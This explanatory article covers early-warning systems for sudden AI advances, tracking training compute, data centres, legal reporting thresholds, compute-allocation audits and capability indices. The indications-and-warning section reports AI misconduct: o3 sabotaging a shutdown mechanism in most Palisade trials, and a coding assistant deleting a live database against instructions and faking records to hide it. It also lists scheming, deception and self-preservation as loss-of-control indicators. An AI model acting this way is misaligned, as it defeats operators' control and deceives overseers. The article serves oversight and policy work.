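# Early-warning systems for shifts in AI compute and capability

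## What an early-warning system for AI has to do

An early-warning system for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of measurements, people and agreed procedures for alerting decision-makers, while they still have time to act, when AI is advancing faster or more dangerously than they had planned for. The people who run one track the computing power that goes into AI models and what those models can do. By late 2026, companies, research groups and governments each had pieces of such a system, but the pieces were rarely connected.

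The following example is invented but uses real figures. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. By Epoch AI's count, the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. Suppose an outside testing group extends that line and expects a leading score of 176.5 in mid-June 2027. It decides beforehand that a score of 181.5, five points above the line, will trigger an alert. On 16 June it tests an unreleased model that a developer plans to put on sale on 16 July, and the model scores 184.

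The surplus of 7.5 points equals a little over six months of progress at the old pace. Two named analysts get a message the same day and spend eleven days trying to disprove the result. They find that some test questions had leaked into the model's training data, rerun the tests without them and get 182.5, still a point above the alarm level. The developer shows them that it used no more computing power than for its previous model, so a better training method probably explains the jump. On 27 June the analysts report the corrected score, the likely cause and their remaining doubts to the coordinator, here a government institute. The institute runs its own tests and finds that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks. On 1 July the developer, which had agreed to such a step the year before, delays the release by six weeks and cuts the number of employees who can copy the model.

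The alert came 30 days before the planned release. A delay would have been useless after the release, so the lead time was 30 days. Checking took 11 of those days, and the coordinator deliberated for another 4.

### The six parts

Any early-warning system for AI has six parts: an indicator (the index), a baseline (the line rising 14 points a year), an alarm level (five points above the line), a check, a notification and a response.

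Without an indicator, people would have first learned of the model's abilities from the break-ins. An indicator also needs a baseline, because a score of 184 is otherwise just a new record, and AI records fall every few weeks. A badly chosen baseline is nearly as harmful as having none. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models from outside, judged in November 2026 that capabilities at the developer Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Analysts who had treated that doubled pace as normal would have expected 187 points in June and found 184 slightly disappointing.

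Fixing the alarm level in advance, however it balances false alarms against misses, saves analysts from arguing about what counts as alarming a month before a release. The check for leaked questions removed 1.5 points of the surplus. If the leak had been bad enough to explain the whole surplus, a developer that hadn't checked would have delayed a product for no reason. Unless someone has arranged for the analysts to notify the people with authority, those people won't learn about important findings.

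The lack of a planned response is easy to overlook because every earlier step can work perfectly. The coordinator might receive a sound warning with 19 days to go and only then call a meeting to discuss what to do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes a similar gap: researchers have identified warning signs in advanced models, including deception, but comprehensive emergency protocols still need to be developed.

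### Compute, pretraining and loss

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where each addition or multiplication counts as one operation. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 29 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

The work has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model goes through a very large body of text and code and learns to predict, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this equivalently as training a compressor, since anyone who can guess the next word well needs to store less of the text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the guesses turn out on text that the developer kept out of the training data:

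$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gives the right piece a probability of one in four every time has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss instead, which is called perplexity. This model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower values are better for both measures.

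In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that models learn here to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. Kaplan also stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Tracking that loss can therefore miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference in OpenAI's published loss figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,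 almost three years apart, so an observer with only those figures would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress.

Methods also improve, so the same amount of compute yields more capability each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a curve that plots capability against training compute. A better technique, such as filtering the training data, shifts the whole curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute or greater capability with the same compute.

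How fast the curve moves is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates. The first is that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and the other two are that efficiency grows about fourfold and about threefold a year. Their closeness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling prices of openly available models. At the threefold rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two.

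### An early signal and a close one

The great advantage of compute as an indicator is that it is physical. A large data centre needs land, power lines, cooling and many thousands of chips, and construction starts long before anyone can train a model there. Outsiders can follow much of this through satellite images, building permits and chip sales. But they can't see what the developer runs inside, and the size of a training run has become a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be.

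A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP can miss strong ones. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the correction that two years of threefold annual gains would require.

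In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. These agreements assume that anyone able to build a dangerous model needs a cluster large enough for inspectors to monitor. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's strongest to have used more compute. Even so, compute measurements can now rule out less than they once could. In the invented case, they gave no warning because the developer's compute use had not changed.

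Capability indicates danger much more directly than compute does, because a model that can break into networks is a threat regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the testers in the example got their first results a month before the release. Pretraining loss is available somewhat earlier, because the developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan considers it a good forecast of a model's strength at that point, but the forecast doesn't cover the gains from reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of o3's improvement.

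### Indications and warning

Intelligence services have long had to act on early but inconclusive signs. During the Cold War, US analysts developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They focus on loss of control, when the human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what an AI system does. They do not cover compute, but the method also applies to it.

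It rests on a distinction between two similar words. An *indicator* is something that might happen and would matter if it did; it answers the question "What should we watch for?" An *indication* is evidence that it has happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues an aim its makers did not intend
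- gradual drift in behaviour

In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, which is one indication of self-preservation. Clearer instructions later reduced this behaviour but did not end it in every model. In the invented case, the indicator was "a score five points above the baseline", and the indication was the score of 184 on 16 June.

The separation is useful because analysts who write down the indicators first know where to collect data and find it harder to explain away an awkward result. To make the indications clear to a minister, the authors propose five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

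| Level | Colour and name | What observers have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Green, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Orange, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
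| 4 | Red, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

Ritika Verma, one of the authors, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* that the levels should help policymakers identify when to pause, take stock and intervene. The levels would have to be unambiguous to do this, and they are not quite. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. As an isolated incident in real use, the case belongs at level 2. Yet Verma and her co-authors find deception, self-preservation and scheming in this pattern of behaviour, and the assistant concealed its actions and caused measurable harm. These are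 all criteria for level 4. The wording doesn't make clear whether level 4 requires every criterion or any one of them, so two careful analysts could report different levels from the same facts.

The paper takes no position on the current level, and it names three limits of the method: future systems may escape control in ways nobody has listed, systems may already be in use everywhere by level 4, and AI can act faster than people can respond. The second limit is serious because, above level 2, the scale depends largely on incidents that have already happened. Measurements of compute and capability can come earlier, but they reveal less about how a system will behave. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology has since applied its method to several 2026 incidents in which frontier models broke through their intended boundaries and acted against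 real systems without authorisation.

### Who watches and who acts

Developers have the fullest and earliest information, including their own compute, loss and test results, and they can stop a training run the same afternoon. But stopping loses them revenue and puts them behind competitors, which gives them a reason to read an unclear signal as harmless. Pachocki would still start with them. Under his proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

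Outside evaluators have less to lose from bad news, but they depend on the developer for access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access and kept the right to redact. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Readers therefore have little means of checking those conclusions.

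Secrecy also delays detection. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February. Outsiders first saw evidence of a possible break in the trend some nine months after it began.

Governments, unlike evaluators, can order a delay, but they depend on others' measurements to know when to do so. Rival states are in a worse position. No foreign company will show them its loss curves, so they must judge from chip purchases, construction sites and published models. Any response they choose, from diplomacy to sabotage, also has to work on a programme they do not control. Because most of what they can measure is compute, its weakening link to capability hurts them more than anyone else.

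## Watching for unexpected movements of compute

Observers can detect computing power at five points between the chip factory and the finished model. People close to the computers can tell more exactly what a developer is doing, but they are fewer and find out later than people who follow chip orders.

| Source | What it shows | How early | Main cause of error | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
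| Chip production and sales | How much computing power exists and roughly who buys it | Months to years before a model | Secret output and buyers | Chip makers; researchers in part |
| Customs data and smuggling cases | Chips that cross borders | Usually after delivery | Shipments nobody caught | Customs officers, prosecutors |
| Satellite images and power supply | Where a site is, how large, and when it starts up | Often a year or more before start-up | Unknown chips inside; gaps between images | Anyone who buys images |
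| Cloud providers' records | Who rents how many chips, for how long | From the first day of rental | Incomplete knowledge of the customer | The provider; governments with a legal right to ask |
| Developers' own reports | What the chips are doing | From the planning stage inside the company, weeks later outside | Wrong labels, selective publication | The developer and any auditor it admits |

### Chips on the move

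Chip sales give the broadest baseline. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. That is about 26% a quarter, so record quarters are normal, but 60% growth in one quarter would need explaining.

One developer's compute can grow rapidly even while world chip sales stay on trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Any of them could therefore double its compute by renting chips that already exist. To follow such movements, Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips and, since September 2026, who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five large developers. Ownership data alone would be misleading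 because some of these developers run mainly on rented machines, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Spending is another clue, but it is easy to misread. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, or about $4.5 billion a quarter. Fourfold annual growth would have raised that to roughly $7.5 billion by the third quarter, but the reported figure is about 30% higher. Anthropic may have bought far more than its trend implied, or "compute and infrastructure" may cover more than "compute". An analyst would have to check the definitions before issuing an alert.

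There are few reliable sales figures for Chinese chips, so analysts instead count high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that every advanced AI chip needs. Epoch AI expects the US chip designer Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The estimate is therefore good enough for some decisions, even if nobody knows the true number.

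Smuggled chips are much harder to count. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The shipments dated from October 2024 to May 2025, so the public learned of them at least half a year after they took place. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range runs from a quantity that would hardly matter to a leading developer to enough chips to fill several very large clusters.

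### A data centre seen from orbit

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much an outsider can learn about a site without entering it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), last updated in November, estimates that the site has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert another chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's.

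Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building limits how much computing can happen inside. Epoch AI identifies that equipment in satellite images and uses a model to estimate the building's electrical power from it. It then works out which chips Huawei could have installed (the Ascend 910B and 910C) and how much computing they deliver for that power. Cooling also helps distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones. Epoch AI found cooling on the scale that AI needs in the west and south of the site, but not in the north.

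The analysts look for small signs of activity to decide when a building has started up. A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear in the image. The analysts also look for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars outside the door.

| Date | What Epoch AI saw or expects | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Workers begin clearing land | 0 | – |
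| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Building 4 has cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stands over it | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| 22 December 2026 | Building 2 running (forecast) | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| 17 February 2028 | Building 6 running (forecast) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

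Capacity at Horinger roughly doubled between May and August 2026, but the increase was foreseeable. Epoch AI had images of Building 5 as a shell from February 2025, so a careful baseline would have included it. A warning sign would be a building that started up a year early, or one that nobody had noticed.

The entry gives no error range, but its figures point to three sources of error. Building 4 was idle, or at least not fully running, on 5 March and running on 12 May, leaving a 68-day window for the start date. The conversion from power to computing depends on the chips. The present site needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while the forecast for Building 6, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, implies more than 3.5. An analyst who knew only the power supply and guessed the wrong chip could easily be off by more than half. For Building 6, Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei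 will fill 76% of the available places, the rate reported for the wider Horinger area. Filling all of them would add almost a third to the forecast.

Satellite images also can't show what the chips are working on, because the fans turn the same way whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Sites that nobody declares

Horinger began with an official ceremony, and other builders are just as open. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the company's giant Hyperion data centre himself in July 2025. Satellite images confirm the size and timetable of such sites, but finding a site that its owner wants to hide is harder.

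Cankaya considers large, concentrated compute difficult to conceal (*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). This is plausible for a site that draws as much power as a town, but nobody appears to have published a tested estimate of how long an undeclared one would go unnoticed. In general, observers miss sites because they cannot inspect every place often, smaller sites leave fainter traces, and a data centre can resemble other industrial buildings.

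At Horinger, 20 months passed between the clearing of the land and the first running building. If observers had a 5% chance each month of recognising a similar but undeclared site, the chance that they would miss it for all 20 months would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 10% monthly chance, it would be about 12%. Even at these modest rates, observers would catch most sites of this kind before they start up, but a government can't plan around either figure until somebody has measured the real rate. That measurement would have to treat new construction and converted buildings separately, since a conversion may take much less time.

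### What providers and developers know

Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, know how many chips a customer is using and for how long, which satellites can't detect. Thousands of chips running together for weeks suggest a large training run. The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so much of the rest might be available to a developer that nobody is watching.

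Governments mostly lack access to these records. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs such a "Know Your Customer" scheme, similar to banks' identity checks, because without it the government cannot know how China is using compute. The records would still have gaps, because each provider sees only its own share of a customer's work, and a developer with its own data centres may not use a provider.

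Cankaya examines a more intrusive option, in which devices on a data centre's network cables would let inspectors check whether the centre is being used as declared. Encrypted traffic is one of the problems such devices would have to overcome. They might one day help states check each other's compute after an alert.

Developers know from the start exactly how much compute they use to train a model, but most keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders have guessed badly. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people outside the company had generally overestimated the compute it needed to train Claude. He acknowledged that publishing the information would lose Anthropic some competitive advantage but thought the matter too important to keep quiet. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, wants every developer to publish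 the training compute of each model, which they could do immediately because they already know it.

### When a training run crosses a legal line

Laws on notification rely on a quick calculation. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that peak:

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

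The cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.9 days and 10²⁶ after about 29 days. In a 90-day run, it reaches about 3.1 × 10²⁶. At the same utilisation, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10²⁶ in about 18 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or roughly twice that with the 16-bit arithmetic developers often use. Both figures assume that the whole site is used to train a single model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or the developer knowing that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate the total training compute before a large pretraining run begins and allow an error of up to 30%.

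The words "knows that it will" matter because they can start the two weeks before a developer crosses the threshold. On the example cluster, a developer that started counting only when it crossed the threshold could notify the Commission on day 17, by which time the run would have used about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer that books 100,000 chips for three months has already planned how to use them, so the two weeks should normally start before the run does. The Commission would then have more than two months' notice of the finished model.

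The United States once had a similar rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, the size of the one in the example, so officials would have learned of a cluster before anyone trained a model on it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not since passed a law requiring companies to report large training runs.

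California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report for each one they release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

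Neither state requires a developer to report that a training run has passed 10²⁶ operations. The threshold only determines which companies the law covers, so it provides much weaker early warning than the European notice. California may first learn of a model through its release, an incident or a summary of internal risks.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the best-known case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because it rises with capability, and so with risk. Developers can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test, and outsiders can check it. But they also argued that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. In their view, it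 should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should inform later decisions.

A first filter can send many harmless models on for testing, since the tests will show that they are harmless. Missing a dangerous model is far worse, because nobody will then test it.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that this is already happening. The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish cited by backslashN, which also quotes Anthropic's statement that many models used "considerably less". As a practical example, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ line alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation.

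Better methods explain how a fixed line loses its value. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is:

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

At a sixfold annual gain, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. The example cluster could then reach it in less than five days instead of 29. Anthropic's proposal to lower the US threshold to 10²⁵ would therefore compensate for only about 15 months of progress at this rate.

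Regulators could keep lowering the line, but it would eventually stop working as a filter. Three years of sixfold annual gains would bring the figure down to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could supply in 13 days. A great many companies and universities could obtain that much compute. Most of them would not know the methods behind the gains, at least at first, so the line would cover large numbers of harmless models to catch a few dangerous ones. Even a line at 10²⁵ FLOP would affect developers unequally. McCandlish expects it to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

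Heim and Koessler are still partly right. Compute is the only one of these measures available before a model exists, and a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP still deserves attention. But a single fixed threshold depends on a stable connection between compute and capability over time and between developers, and that is where the connection has weakened most. A sensible rule would keep the early notice and also cover developers whose models do well in tests. McCandlish similarly wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

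Another weakness is that developers run many experiments before the final training run, and the compute those experiments use does not count towards any single model's total. People confused the cost of one run with a developer's total resources, which contributed to the market scare over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025.

### How a company divides its compute

A developer can speed up its research without getting more chips by reassigning chips that serve its customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two invented examples of how a company might divide its compute, one before and one after it deliberately slows down. In reverse order, the same figures describe a company that is speeding up.

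| Use of compute | Slower research | Faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 51% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 1% | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 11% | 4% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 19% | 64% |
| Other research, including safety | 11% | 4% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Total compute is the same in both columns, so chip sales, satellite images and the power supply would show no change. But the share of compute that improves capabilities, including the customer use that feeds back into training, has risen 3.3-fold, from 20% to 66%.

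How much faster would progress become? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work by AI as well as by people. Progress needs both labour and compute, because researchers have to come up with ideas and then use compute to test them. If labour stays the same, 3.3 times the research compute makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If labour also grows 3.3-fold, perhaps because the company runs more AI researchers on the freed chips, progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so these results are rough.

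A company that turns away paying customers to run more experiments gives up revenue, so it must expect a great deal from those experiments, possibly because its newest model has become good at research. But compute may also have shifted to research because demand dropped, or because engineers found a way to serve the same customers with fewer chips. After an alert based on allocation, analysts should therefore check prices, waiting times and customer numbers before concluding that a breakthrough has occurred.

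Only the company can see the division directly, so Dean and Larsen propose regular reports in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the user, the type of chip and, for research, the code and data.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
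3. It publishes the result, for example every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the group it says does not improve capabilities.
4. An independent auditor checks the report.

They want the reports to appear where false statements have legal consequences, first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in financial filings or under a dedicated law. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing already showed that most of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

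The sorting in step 2 is the hardest part because the same work can serve both safety and capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise prefer to count too much rather than too little. They accept that no definition can track real effects perfectly, and aim for one that reasonable experts would apply consistently and that a company could not escape by describing its projects differently. They reject the simplest solution, counting everything an AI company does, because using remaining compute for safety research or giving the public access to models would then count against the company.

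The 30 sampled projects would probably reveal a large amount of capabilities work in the group they are drawn from, but could easily miss a small amount. The company would choose them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. If a tenth of the group's compute went to capabilities work, the chance that all 30 samples missed it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the share were only 2%, the chance would be 55%. These figures assume that the company chooses at random and describes the projects honestly, which is why the auditor is needed.

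Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough. They list seven points at which a company could cheat, including by using outside compute that never enters the log. They argue that additional checks could hold the error to about 6% even if a company had strong reasons to mislead. This is their own estimate for a scheme they designed, and no company has yet tested it under such pressure. In their blog version of the proposal, they also say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

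If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, the audit would easily detect a move from 20% to 66%. A gradual shift would take longer to detect, since a company that moved one point of its compute to research every two weeks would stay within the error for about three months. Observers would do better to look for several small changes in the same direction than to wait for one large jump. The same reports could later show whether a company was keeping to a limit on research compute.

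In September 2026, Anthropic published three kinds of measurement: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12%. Both figures are shares of research compute, so they cannot show whether chips are moving from customers to research.

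They are also the company's own estimates for a single week, published two months later. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and to have them monitor these figures. An AI-driven share of 12% could be the start of a rapid rise or the result of an unusual week, and it will take a series of comparable weekly figures to tell which.

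## Watching for unexpected jumps in capability

Reports on compute can show that a company has moved chips into research, but not whether the research succeeded. To find that out, observers have to measure the models themselves. Pretraining loss is the earliest measure available, and tests for specific dangers are the most closely tied to the harms that matter. General capability scores, task lengths and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research fall between these two in both timing and closeness to harm.

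### Tests for specific dangers

A dangerous-capability test gives a model part of the work an attacker would have to do. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, with and without access to a model. Testers compare the success rates and call the difference uplift. In cyber tests, the model usually works alone against practice networks or flawed programs, and a script checks whether it got in. Autonomy tests measure skills such as renting a server or copying the model's own files to it.

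The UK government's AI Security Institute published results on cyber skills, virology and self-replication in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The models it tested completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Novices with access to a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as novices with only the internet. Success rates on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60%. These figures are a year old, and the leading models have improved considerably since.

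Such tests cover only dangers somebody thought of in advance. Studies with human novices are also slow, so developers can't repeat them for every new version of a model.

### One score from many tests

A capability index can pick up a general jump that nobody designed a test for. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. For model *m* and test *b*, the expected score is

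$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, the method can score a model from any subset of the tests, so it still works when different models have taken different ones.

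Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. All other scores are estimates with a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in December 2025, at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans almost seven points, or about six months of progress at 14 points a year. One surprising score is therefore weak evidence of a jump, and several models above the trend line are much stronger evidence. Breaks in a trend are also hard to date. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October of that year.

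An index also averages away a jump in a single skill. If a model became far better at breaking into networks but no better at anything else, its index score would hardly change.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A Chinese account of Kaplan's December post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the latest scores as 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which may explain some of the three-point lead.

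### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all.
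3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*.

The curve has roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50% horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

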